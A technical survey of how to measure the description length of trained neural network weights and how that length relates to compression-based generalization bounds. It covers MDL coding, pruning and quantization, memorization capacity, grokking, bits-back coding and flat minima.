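# Description length of trained network weights and compression-based generalization bounds

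## What it means to describe a network in bits

The description length, or code length, of a trained neural network is the number of bits in a message from which a decoder agreed on in advance can rebuild the network. A neural network is a function made of many simple arithmetic units, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in those units, often millions or billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. A computer usually stores each weight in 16 or 32 bits, so a network with a million weights takes up two to four megabytes. If a much shorter message can describe the same network, or one that behaves almost identically, then the weights contain much less information than their number suggests.

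A compression-based generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. The limit tightens as the message describing the network gets shorter relative to the number of training examples. The definition doesn't require a short message to be readable, so the message's length may not measure how much there is to understand in the network.

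### Networks that can fit random labels

A loss measures how wrong a prediction is, for instance 1 for a misclassified image and 0 for a correct one. The training loss is the average loss over the training examples. The test loss is the average over examples held back from training, and it estimates the expected loss on new data from the same source. The generalization gap is the expected loss on new data minus the training loss. A network that has merely memorized its training examples has a low training loss and a large gap.

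*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the classical account of when the generalization gap stays small. A learning method has a guarantee of a small gap if the class of functions it chooses from has low capacity, meaning little ability to fit arbitrary labels. For neural networks, capacity grows with the number of weights, so on this account a network with far more weights than training examples should generalize poorly.

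In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) challenged this account with a simple experiment. They trained an image classifier with 1,649,402 weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. Without the usual measures against overfitting, the network correctly classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images. They then trained the same architecture on random labels. It still fitted every training label, but scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels without any retuning for the task. The paper also proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples, where d is the number of inputs per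 example.

The two CIFAR-10 runs used the same architecture, number of weights and training method, yet the gap was about 14 percentage points in one and 90 in the other. No quantity that depends only on those shared features can explain the difference. Counting parameters can also make a flexible model look simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the textbook example of the family of curves sin(αx), which has only one parameter, α, but can produce every pattern of positive and negative labels on arbitrarily large sets of suitably placed points.

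The runs differed in the weights that training arrived at, and description length is a property of those weights. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) quotes Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that nobody had found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple", and replies that compressed size is such a measure.

### Codes and probabilities

A message is a string of binary digits, and the receiver has to know where each part of it ends. Suppose a sender writes *a* as 0, *b* as 10 and *c* as 01. A receiver who gets 010 cannot tell whether the sender meant *a* then *b*, or *c* then *a*. If the sender writes *c* as 11 instead, the code is prefix-free, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can split any message into codewords by reading from left to right. Grünwald, who gives both codes in *A Tutorial Introduction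 to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, notes that for every uniquely decodable code there is a prefix-free code with the same codeword lengths.

Short codewords are scarce in such a code. Whoever uses 0 as a codeword gives up every other string that starts with 0, which is half of them. Kraft's inequality makes the scarcity exact. If L(x) is the length of the codeword for x, then in any prefix-free code

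Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all the objects that have codewords. Conversely, for any list of whole-number lengths that satisfies the inequality, a prefix-free code with those lengths exists. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives a proof that one can draw. Let a codeword of length L stand for the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins with it; the interval has width 2^(−L). Since no codeword begins another, the intervals do not overlap, and their widths cannot add up to more than 1. For the converse, cut intervals of the required widths from the left end, widest first, and read off the codewords.

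Here is a code for four networks, A to D:

| Network | Codeword | Length L | Interval | 2^(−L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 110 | 3 | 3/4 to 7/8 | 1/8 |
| D | 111 | 3 | 7/8 to 1 | 1/8 |

The last column adds up to 1, so it is a probability distribution over the four networks. Conversely, a distribution gives a code in which each network of probability P has a codeword of log₂(1/P) bits, rounded up. Choosing a code for networks therefore means choosing a distribution over them, although the sender need not believe that networks occur with those frequencies. If they do, the code in the table averages 1.75 bits per network, and no other prefix-free code has a lower average. Giving every network a two-bit codeword would average 2 bits. The difference of 0.25 bits is a KL divergence, the average number of extra bits a sender needs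 when coding samples from one distribution with a code built for another.

Most strings do not compress. Of the 2^n strings of n binary digits, a code fixed in advance can shorten at most a fraction 2^(−k) by more than k digits, which for k = 20 is less than one in a million. The code must be fixed in advance because, as Grünwald points out, anyone who has already seen a string can design a code that represents it with the single digit 1.

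This counting argument already distinguishes the two networks of Zhang and colleagues. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes amount to 50,000 × log₂10, or about 166,000 bits. A receiver who has the images can run the network that fits those labels and read them off, so any message that conveys the network exactly also conveys the labels. Except with negligible probability, the message therefore cannot be much shorter than 166,000 bits, which is still far less than the 53 million bits that 1,649,402 weights occupy at 32 bits each. This lower bound does not apply to the network trained on the true labels, because true labels follow from the images in some regular way, so how short its message can get must be measured.

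### The shortest program and the two-part code

The most general decoder is a general-purpose computer. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints the object and then halts. Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 digits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. The second is a record of fair coin tosses, and the shortest program for it will almost certainly contain the whole record. The third, in which about one digit in five is a 1, lies between them. A code built for a coin with that bias needs about 0.72 bits per digit, or about 7,200 bits in all.

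The choice of programming language changes the length of an object's shortest program by at most a constant that does not depend on the object, because a program in one language can run in another if an interpreter precedes it. Grünwald adds that this constant can outweigh everything else when there is little data.

A more serious problem is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that short program would describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

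Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, which he introduced in 1978, gives up the general-purpose computer in exchange for lengths that people can calculate. In its first form it uses a two-part code, a message that states a model M and then the data D with the model's help. The best model is the one that minimizes

L(M) + L(D|M).

L(M) is the number of bits used to describe the model. If the model assigns probability P(D|M) to the data, a code matched to the model's probabilities describes the data in L(D|M) = log₂(1/P(D|M)) bits, so a better fit shortens this second part of the description. Kolmogorov complexity has a similar two-part form. *Meaningful Information* expresses the shortest description of an object as the description of a particular machine followed by a program for that machine.

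An example similar to one that Grünwald works out shows how a model that takes more bits to state can give a longer total description. Take 1,000 binary digits, of which 200 are 1s. The next digit is a 1 in 152 of the 800 cases after a 0 and in 48 of the 200 cases after a 1. (The receiver treats the string as if a 0 came before it.) Each parameter of a model is a count between 0 and 1,000, which takes log₂1001, or about 10 bits, to state. The table omits the bits needed to name which of the four models follows, because that number would be the same for each.

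| Model | Parameters | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Biased coin | 1 | 10.0 | 721.9 | 731.9 |
| Chance of a 1 depends on the previous digit | 2 | 19.9 | 720.2 | 740.1 |
| Chance of a 1 depends on the previous ten digits | 1,024 | 10,206 | at least 0 | at least 10,206 |

The model that uses the previous digit fits the data better than the biased coin, which it contains as a special case. The better fit saves 1.7 bits, but the extra parameter adds 10. The model with 1,024 parameters could predict every digit perfectly, but its total description would still be longer. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, using the previous digit would save 17.4 bits and the extra parameter would add only 13.3, so the model with the extra parameter would give the shorter total description. The principle favors a longer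 model when its better fit to the data at hand saves more bits than its extra parameters add, and does not imply that the world is simple.

For a classifier, M is the set of weights and D is the list of training labels. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a transmission from Alice to Bob, who already has the images and lacks only the labels. Alice sends the weights, then sends each label using log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability that the network gives to that label. The average number of bits per label over the training set is the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers are trained to minimize. Ordinary training therefore shortens the second part of the message without directly penalizing the length of the first.

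### What the decoder has already, and how much error it may make

Each of these lengths is relative to a decoder. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the description length of x, given a decoding function D, as the length of the shortest input z for which D(z) = x. Anything the decoder already contains does not count toward that length. Wilson uses the complexity of a network given its architecture, so the number and arrangement of the units do not count. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) also takes the compression and decompression method as given. A random seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, can also be excluded from the length if it is part of the decoder.

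The description length depends heavily on what the decoder already has. Suppose an untrained network has 1,649,402 weights drawn from a random-number generator. Written out, the weights take 53 million bits. If the decoder has the architecture and the generator, a 32-bit seed is enough, and if the seed is also agreed in advance, the message is empty. Similarly, a decoder that already contained a trained network would need no description of its weights, just as the digit 1 can stand for a string already seen.

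The remedy is to fix the decoder before looking at the data and to count the bits needed to specify every later choice. An experimenter who tries 1,024 decoding schemes and keeps the best one must add ten bits to the description to tell the receiver which scheme was used. Lotfi and colleagues, for example, adjust the settings of their compression method to each network and include those settings in its description, which adds a few bits.

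Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that there is no encoding-independent fact about which individual models are simple, because a hypothesis that is short under one encoding can be long under another. They accept that compression bounds apply to individual networks. But those bounds are tight only when the networks that fit the data are short under the chosen code, which the theorem does not guarantee. Their objection counts against calling a network simple in itself, but not against saying that it takes a certain number of bits with a given decoder, provided that the decoder was fixed in advance. Whether trained networks are short under that decoder must then be tested by experiment.

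Tolerance for error matters as much as the decoder. Engineers who compress networks rarely reproduce the weights exactly. They look for a nearly equivalent network with a shorter description, and so the length depends on how much loss they accept:

L_ε = the smallest L(w′) among weights w′ whose loss exceeds that of the original weights by at most ε.

As ε rises, L_ε falls or stays the same, so a description length is incomplete without the corresponding loss. The theorems apply to the network that the decoder rebuilds from the compressed description. This includes the coding result in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), which holds whether or not the experimenter simplified the network before encoding it.

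A description can contain unnecessary bits even when the function must stay exactly the same. In a layer of 512 interchangeable units, the sender can list the units in any order without changing the network's output, as long as each unit's connections move with it. There are 512! such orders, so a code that records one particular order uses log₂(512!), or about 3,900, bits on information that doesn't affect any prediction.

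A compressed file therefore gives an upper limit on a network's information content. Wilson's method is to train a network, store it compactly and measure the file. Because the receiver must know where the file ends, Lotfi and colleagues add roughly twice the logarithm of its length, or about 40 bits for a file of a million bits. A better compressor can lower the total, so failing to compress a network doesn't prove that it has no short description. For example, a standard compression program would find almost nothing to remove from the untrained network's 53 million bits, even though 32 bits are enough to describe it. Lower limits are available only in special cases such as random labels, where a counting argument gives one.

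## Coding the weights directly with pruning, quantization and entropy coding

The most direct description of a trained network is a list of its weights. Engineers shorten the list by pruning, which sets some weights to zero so that they need not be stored, and by quantization, which restricts the remaining weights to a small set of values. Entropy coding then gives the frequent values shorter codewords. *Deep Compression* (Han, Mao and Dally, 2015) combined these steps into one pipeline to make image classifiers fit on mobile phones. Its main example is AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier whose 61 million weights take up 240 MB at 32 bits each.

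### One network through the pipeline

Han and colleagues first prune the trained network by deleting every connection whose weight is smaller than a threshold, then retrain the rest to make up for the loss. This leaves AlexNet with 6.7 million weights, about 11% of the original number. At 32 bits each they take 27 MB, but the receiver also has to know which connections they belong to. For each weight, the sender therefore also sends its distance from the previous remaining weight, in 4 bits. If the distance is too large for 4 bits, the sender inserts a zero weight and starts counting again from there.

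Quantization groups the remaining weights of each layer into clusters of similar values and gives every weight in a cluster the same value. The sender lists these shared values once, in a codebook, and then sends a short pointer for each weight. AlexNet's convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, have 256 shared values each and so need 8-bit pointers. In its fully connected layers, where every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before, 32 values and 5-bit pointers are enough. A second round of retraining adjusts the shared values, so all the weights in a cluster change together.

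Han and colleagues illustrate the saving with a layer of 16 weights that share four values. The codebook takes 4 × 32 = 128 bits and the pointers take 16 × 2 = 32, so the message is 160 bits long instead of 16 × 32 = 512. The codebook makes up most of the message in this small example, but very little of it in a layer with millions of weights.

The last step is Huffman coding, which builds a prefix-free code from a table of symbol frequencies. It joins the two rarest symbols, treats the pair as one symbol, and repeats this until a single tree remains. Rare symbols end up deep in the tree and get long codewords. In AlexNet, Huffman coding cuts the average pointer from 5.4 bits to 4 and the average distance from 4 bits to 3.2. It does not change the weights, so it does not affect accuracy.

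| AlexNet | Size | Bits per original weight | Error on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 240 MB | 32 | 42.78% |
| Pruned, positions not counted | 27 MB | 3.5 | 42.77% |
| Pruned and quantized, with positions and codebooks | 8.9 MB | 1.2 | 42.78% |
| The same after Huffman coding | 6.9 MB | 0.9 | 42.78% |

The largest layer has 38 million weights, of which 3.4 million (9%) remain after pruning. After Huffman coding, each remaining weight needs 3.9 bits for its value and 3.2 bits for its position, or about 24 million bits in total. The codebook adds 32 × 32 = 1,024 bits. The layer's reported size is 2.39% of the original, or 29 million bits, and filler zeros probably account for most of the other 5 million. With so few weights left, many of the distances between them are too large for 4 bits, and each filler zero takes as many bits as a real entry. Across the four networks that Han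 and colleagues compressed, positions take up roughly as much space as values, so counting only the remaining weights gives about half of a pruned network's description length.

Pruning and quantization work better together. When Han and colleagues used either one alone, AlexNet's accuracy began to fall sharply once the network was below 8% of its original size. Using both, they compressed it to 3% without losing accuracy. Compressing it further, with 4-bit pointers in the convolutional layers and 2-bit pointers in the others, raised the error by 1.99 percentage points.

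A 35-fold reduction saves a lot of storage on a phone, but the compressed AlexNet still takes 6.9 MB, or 55 million bits. Listing the labels for ImageNet's 1.2 million training images at about 10 bits each would take only about 12 million bits, so the compressed network is more than four times as long as the labels it was trained on.

### Training a few numbers and expanding them

Deep Compression starts from a network in which training has adjusted every weight separately. Random subspace training instead adjusts a few numbers, which a fixed random matrix expands into all the weights:

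θ = θ₀ + Pw.

Here θ is the vector of all D weights, θ₀ is its random starting value, P is a random D × d matrix, and w is a vector of d numbers, with d much smaller than D. Training changes only w. Each step computes the gradient of the loss for all D weights as usual, then multiplies it by the transpose of P to get the gradient for w. All the weights can change, but together they can move in only d independent directions.

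The method works as a code because θ₀ and P contain no information about the data, so the receiver can regenerate both from a seed and the sender has to transmit only w. According to Lotfi and colleagues, earlier researchers used the technique only to measure how hard a task is, by finding the smallest d at which a network could still fit the training data. Harder tasks need a larger d and therefore a longer message. P can be awkwardly large, with 500 million entries for 500,000 weights and d = 1,000. Lotfi and colleagues build it from two much smaller random matrices and find that this works about as well and runs much faster.

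They then quantize w to L levels, learning the levels and the numbers in w at the same time, and code the result in at most

⌈d·H(p)⌉ + L(16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) + 2 bits,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If a share p_k of the numbers sits at level k, then H(p) = Σ p_k log₂(1/p_k) is the average number of bits needed to say which level a number has. Arithmetic coding comes close to this average because it encodes the whole list as a single fraction between 0 and 1 and so avoids rounding every codeword up to a whole bit. The 2 at the end covers what little it wastes. Each level also needs 16 bits in the codebook, and ⌈log₂ d⌉ bits to state how many of the d numbers use it.

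Some small cases show how the terms compare:

| Numbers coded (d) | Levels and their shares | ⌈d·H(p)⌉ | L(16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) | Total with the final 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 levels: 80%, 10%, 10% | 922 | 78 | 1,002 |
| 1,000 | 16 levels, equal shares | 4,000 | 416 | 4,418 |
| 100 | 3 levels: 80%, 10%, 10% | 93 | 69 | 164 |

In the first case, each number takes about one bit. If those 1,000 numbers expand into a network of 500,000 weights, the message uses 0.002 bits per weight. Finer levels make the message more than four times as long, so they are worth using only if they improve the fit enough. In the last case, the codebook and the counts make up over 40% of the message, so reducing d to a tenth shortens the message by less than a factor of ten.

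With this code, Lotfi and colleagues describe a LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, that classifies the handwritten digits of MNIST. The description takes 0.38 KB, while Han and colleagues needed 44 KB for their LeNet-5. However, Han and colleagues kept the accuracy of the original network, while Lotfi and colleagues chose d and L to get the best guarantee on test error and accepted some training error in exchange for a shorter message. Lotfi and colleagues' ImageNet network takes 46.3 KB, or about 370,000 bits, far fewer than the 12 million bits in the list of labels.

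### Rounding the weights of a language model

Repeatedly retraining a language model with billions of weights takes a lot of compute, so *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler, 2022) quantizes a finished model in one pass. It reports quantizing a model with 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four GPU hours, with negligible loss of accuracy. At 3 bits per weight, the message is about 66 GB, compared with 350 GB at 16 bits.

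Simple rounding moves each weight to the nearest allowed value independently of the others. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in order, and after each one it adjusts the weights not yet rounded to cancel as much of the error in the layer's output as possible. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, each with weight 0.4, the inputs are almost always equal, and the allowed weights are whole numbers. Rounding the weights separately gives 0 and 0, so the output falls from 0.8 times the input to 0. If the first weight is rounded to 0 and the missing 0.4 is added to the second, the second becomes 0.8 and rounds to 1. The output is then off by 0.2 times the input instead of 0.8. This works only because the two inputs rise and fall together. GPTQ estimates such relations from a sample of text, and they are the "second-order information" on which Frantar and colleagues base the method.

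Rounding to about 4 bits has since become routine. Wang, Wang and Ziyin (2026), in *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks*, cite as established that language models largely keep their capabilities at 4 bits per weight. Researchers are still working on compensating for rounding errors. For example, *G²PTQ* (2026) proposes a generalized gradient compensation and compares it with GPTQ. More extreme rounding produces ternary weights, which take only three values and so need at most log₂3, or about 1.58, bits each. Frantar and colleagues claim "reasonable accuracy" for GPTQ at 2 bits and with ternary weights, a weaker claim than they make for 3 and 4 bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, note that models can keep much of their utility below 2 bits per weight.

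A description length is incomplete without the added loss, which none of these phrases includes. The bit width also leaves out the scaling factors that many quantization schemes store for each group of weights.

### Bits stored and bits learned

A file of network weights can contain far more bits than the network has learned from its data. Morris and colleagues measured how many bits small language models learn by training them on sequences of random tokens, which have no patterns and can only be memorized. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carried log₂2048 = 11 bits and a sequence 704. After training, the researchers computed how many bits the sequences would take in a code built from the model's probabilities. The amount memorized is the difference between the original 704 bits per sequence and this new length.

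The saving grew with the amount of training data and then levelled off. Morris and colleagues took the highest value as the model's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights across models of different depths and widths, so doubling the storage increased capacity by only 9%. One model with 6.86 million parameters memorized 25.1 million bits of data and takes up 110 million bits at 16 bits per parameter.

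If a network is filled to capacity with random data, its capacity is also a lower limit on its description length, by the same counting argument as for the network that fitted random labels. Since that capacity is 3.5 bits per parameter, compressing the network to 2 bits per parameter would lose some of the data. If a language model trained on ordinary text keeps much of its usefulness at 2 bits per parameter, that usefulness does not depend on 3.5 separate bits in every parameter.

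Other estimates are lower. Morris and colleagues compare their result with that of Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who used quantization to estimate that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels with another family of transformers and finds about 0.78 bits per parameter. These numbers depend on what the model has to memorize and how well training succeeds. Each is the amount that a particular training procedure stored. A better procedure might store more, so none is an upper limit on what the architecture can store.

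On real text the measurement is harder, because a model can predict a sentence well without having memorized it. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a model that can do arithmetic would correctly predict a training sentence stating the value of 2¹⁰⁰ without having seen it. They therefore count as "unintended memorization" only the bits that the trained model saves beyond those saved by a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the language. In their experiments, small models memorized individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity, then began to generalize, and performance on new text improved. One explanation they offer is that a full model can fit more data only by using the same information for several examples. A reusable rule can save many more bits on the data than it takes up in the weights, so on real text the number of bits saved is no longer a lower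 bound on description length.

### Compressibility during training

If generalizing means replacing many separate facts with a rule, a network's description might get shorter when it begins to generalize. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) looked for this shortening in networks that grok, meaning that they first memorize their training examples and only much later, and suddenly, do well on new ones. The networks were one- or two-layer transformers that learned addition, subtraction, multiplication or division modulo 113, where only the remainder after division by 113 matters. Each operation has 113² = 12,769 possible problems, and the networks trained on 20% or 30% of them.

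DeMoss and colleagues first compressed the raw weights with bzip2, an ordinary compression program. The file size hardly changed as the network went from memorizing the training examples to solving every problem, because most of the file encoded random starting values and other noise. They then used lossy compression, which replaced each weight matrix with one of lower rank (a product of two thin matrices), rounded the remaining numbers, and ran bzip2 on the result. They searched for the settings that gave the smallest file without changing the training loss by more than a tolerance ε. The resulting file size is a practical version of the length L_ε, and the files are 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by the simpler methods.

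By this measure, the description length rises while the network memorizes and falls as it starts to generalize. Networks trained without regularization, a pressure toward simpler weights, kept a high description length and never generalized. The rise and fall appeared at several tolerances but depended on a good compressor. With rounding alone, the files were about twice as large, and the pattern disappeared for some of the networks.

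DeMoss and colleagues suggest that the drop in complexity drives grokking. Their experiments show that the two occur together, but can't show that one causes the other, because regularization both pushes the weights toward simplicity and makes generalization possible. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also finds that several measures of complexity fall together when the network starts to generalize. It describes its explanation as a hypothesis consistent with the observations, "not a proof about SGD" (the usual training method). With so few training problems, even the shortest descriptions in DeMoss and colleagues' experiments were too long to guarantee anything about test error.

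The Pythia language models, by contrast, became harder to compress over a large part of training. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) examined saved copies of these models from many stages of training, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each copy, it reports the smallest number of quantization levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. It compares this number with an estimate of the local learning coefficient, which is the exponent λ in the rule that the volume of nearby weight settings with excess loss below ε shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε goes to zero. Over that part of training, the number of levels rose linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98), and both increased as training went on.

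The close fit is good evidence that the two quantities are related, but Urdshals and colleagues left some of the copies out of the fits. Their derivation also predicts a straight line for the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but they report a straight line for the number of levels itself. The estimate of the coefficient is sensitive to its settings, and nobody knows the true value for a large transformer. The tolerance of 0.5 is also large. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, an increase of that size divides the probability of the correct next token by about 1.65 on average.

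The results don't contradict each other, because the modular arithmetic networks had a small, fixed set of training problems and a short rule that covered all of them. A language model is trained on a continuing supply of new text and can keep learning from it. A falling description length is therefore not a general sign of learning.

### Paying for parameters that learned nothing

The main weakness of direct coding is that the message grows with the number of parameters, even if the extra parameters have learned nothing. A code that sends each weight in 4 bits needs 40 million bits for an untrained network with 10 million weights and 4 billion bits for one with a billion. The raw files in DeMoss and colleagues' experiments have the same problem.

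Pruning makes the description length depend less on network size but doesn't remove the dependence. Suppose that a million weights survive and that every pattern of survivors is equally likely. Their positions take about 4.7 million bits in a network of 10 million weights and about 11.4 million bits in a network of a billion. This growth is much slower than with quantization, but the larger network still takes more bits to describe, even if its surviving weights compute the same function.

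The formula for random subspace coding doesn't contain D, so in principle a larger network need not have a longer description. In practice, Lotfi and colleagues found that their method gave better guarantees for networks with fewer parameters, although larger networks tend to do better on new data. They suspect their compression is still far from the best possible, and that larger networks might be more compressible than small ones with a nonlinear method.

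Wang and colleagues prove that for some networks the extra width is unnecessary. They consider a multilayer perceptron, a network in which each layer is fully connected to the next, and show that a much narrower network with the same number of layers can compute almost the same function. For a given network with L layers and d_in inputs, hidden layers of width

O((log(L/ε))^(d_in))

are enough to keep the outputs within ε of the original for every input in a bounded region. The notation O( ) leaves out constant factors. The original width doesn't appear in the formula.

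The proof uses the fact that a sufficiently smooth function is almost determined near a point by its value and derivatives there. With d_in inputs there are C(d_in + k, k) derivatives up to order k, counting the value itself, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A layer's contribution is a weighted sum over its units, so matching these derivatives means solving one linear equation per derivative for each output of the sum. There is a solution that uses no more units than there are derivatives. The construction keeps those units, recalculates their outgoing weights and removes the others. The remaining error shrinks by a constant factor each time k goes up by one. With two inputs and k = 10, 66 units per layer are enough, whether the layer began with 500 units or a million.

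In one test, Wang and colleagues trained networks with two inputs and three hidden layers of 512 units on a smooth function. In the median case, 28 units per layer kept the error within 5% of the original, with 304 times fewer parameters. These networks did not satisfy one of the theorem's assumptions, so the construction may work in cases the proof does not cover. It also worked on untrained networks with random weights. Coding the weights of one of the full-size networks directly takes millions of bits, although a far smaller network computes nearly the same function.

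The assumptions are strict, however. The activation function, which each unit applies to its summed input, must be analytic, meaning that a power series represents it around every point. This allows sigmoid, tanh and GELU but excludes the widely used ReLU, which has a kink at zero. The weights must be bounded, and the region of inputs must be small enough for the power series to converge. The constants in the formula depend on the network's weights, so they can grow with its width. Wang and colleagues say that the theorem does not give a common limit for a series of ever wider networks unless their constants stay bounded.

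The number of units required depends most on the number of inputs. Matching derivatives up to the fifth order takes 21 units for two inputs, 3,003 for ten and about 3.5 million for fifty. Wang and colleagues point out that common image collections seem to vary in only about 10 to 50 independent ways, but the theorem applies only to inputs that fit such a low-dimensional description exactly, and real images fit it only approximately.

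The result also limits the number of units, not the number of bits. The recalculated weights can be larger than the originals, and the sender would still have to decide how precisely to state them. Deriving a description length from the theorem would require showing how much rounding the narrow network can tolerate. Another way to avoid using bits on unused parameters is to describe the training run instead of the weights, with a code whose length need not depend on the number of parameters.

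## Coding weights only as precisely as the task needs

Quantization usually gives all the weights in a layer the same precision, although a network may tolerate large errors in some of them and almost none in others. Hinton and van Camp called this "a terrible waste of bits" in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). They proposed training the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution for each weight instead of a single value. A large standard deviation means that the network still works when random noise shifts the weight by about that much. A noisy weight takes few bits to send, but the noise adds to the network's errors, so the training labels take more bits to send. Training minimizes the total number of bits for the weights and labels, as in a two-part code.

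### Getting the random bits back

The bits-back argument shows that noisy weights take fewer bits to send than precise ones, even though the sender seems to need to transmit a standard deviation as well as a mean. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) credits the argument first to Wallace, in 1990, and then to Hinton and van Camp.

The sender and receiver agree in advance on a distribution P for each weight, the prior. Training produces another distribution Q, the posterior. As in the two-part code for labels, the receiver already has the training inputs. The transmission then has four steps:

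1. The sender uses a supply of random bits to pick a value w from Q, on a fine grid with spacing t. This uses up log₂(1/(t·Q(w))) random bits.
2. The sender transmits w with a code built for P, which takes log₂(1/(t·P(w))) bits.
3. The sender transmits the labels with the help of the network that has these weights.
4. The receiver, who now has all the training data, runs the same training algorithm, obtains Q, and works out which random bits led to w.

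The random bits in step 1 can be part of another file that the sender wants to transmit. The receiver gets those bits as well, so we subtract their number from the code length in step 2. This cancels t and leaves log₂(Q(w)/P(w)). Its average over Q is the KL divergence from prior to posterior, KL(Q‖P).

Suppose P gives equal probability to 1,024 values of a weight, and the network works equally well with any of 64 neighboring values. The sender uses 6 bits of the other file to choose among the 64, then sends the chosen value in 10 bits. The receiver recovers the 6 bits, so the weight takes a net 4 bits, which is log₂(1,024/64).

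If P and Q are Gaussians with means μ_P and μ_Q and standard deviations σ_P and σ_Q, the cost of one weight in bits is

KL(Q‖P) = (1/ln 2) · [ln(σ_P/σ_Q) + (σ_Q² − σ_P² + (μ_Q − μ_P)²)/(2σ_P²)].

For a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight with mean 0.5 costs:

| Noise in the weight (σ_Q) | Cost in bits | Saving from doubling the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.78 | |
| 0.1 | 2.79 | 0.99 |
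| 0.2 | 1.81 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Doubling the noise from σ_Q to 2σ_Q shortens the message by 1 − 2.16(σ_Q/σ_P)² bits, which is almost exactly one bit when the noise is small relative to the prior. A weight adds no bits when Q equals P. Weights that have no effect on the output can therefore be coded with Q equal to P, and they add nothing to the message length however many there are.

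With this coding, parameters that hold no learned information add no bits to the description length, but only where noise in them doesn't increase the error. If an unneeded unit passes noise to the rest of the network, its outgoing weights must stay close to zero, and specifying that takes bits. The effect of the noise is also hard to calculate. Hinton and van Camp could compute the expected error exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear output units.

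### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

A network that tolerates noise in all its weights lies in a flat part of the loss, where moving the weights a little hardly changes the error. In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight settings with about the same error. They argue from minimum description length that such minima correspond to simple networks that overfit little. They search for a large box around the weights, with one side length per weight, inside which the error stays low. Doubling one side length saves one bit, as does doubling a small amount of noise.

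Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that flatness can change while the function stays the same. The ReLU activation, max(z, 0), doubles its output when its input doubles, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, if a single unit computes w₂·max(w₁x, 0) with both weights equal to 1, adding 0.01 to w₂ changes the output by 1%. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, the unit computes the same function, but adding 0.01 to w₂ changes the output by 10%, and the curvature of the loss in that direction is 100 times as large.

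Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can make the largest curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large, provided the curvature there is not zero in every direction. Volume also fails as a measure of flatness. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the weights can be rescaled without limit, so the connected region of low error around any minimum with nonzero weights in both layers has infinite volume, and all such minima count as equally flat.

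They also point out that KL divergence, unlike flatness, does not depend on how one parametrizes the network, which is true if the change of parameters applies to both P and Q. But a code fixes P in advance, so rescaling a trained network changes only Q. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, show the effect on a single ReLU unit whose noise is as large as its weights. If both weights and the prior's standard deviation are 1, the KL divergence is 1.4 bits. Multiplying one weight by 10 and dividing the other by 10 raises it to 143 bits. The first weight can then take ten times as much noise and the second only a tenth as much, so their combined precision is the same. The extra bits come from the larger weight, which is very unlikely under the prior.

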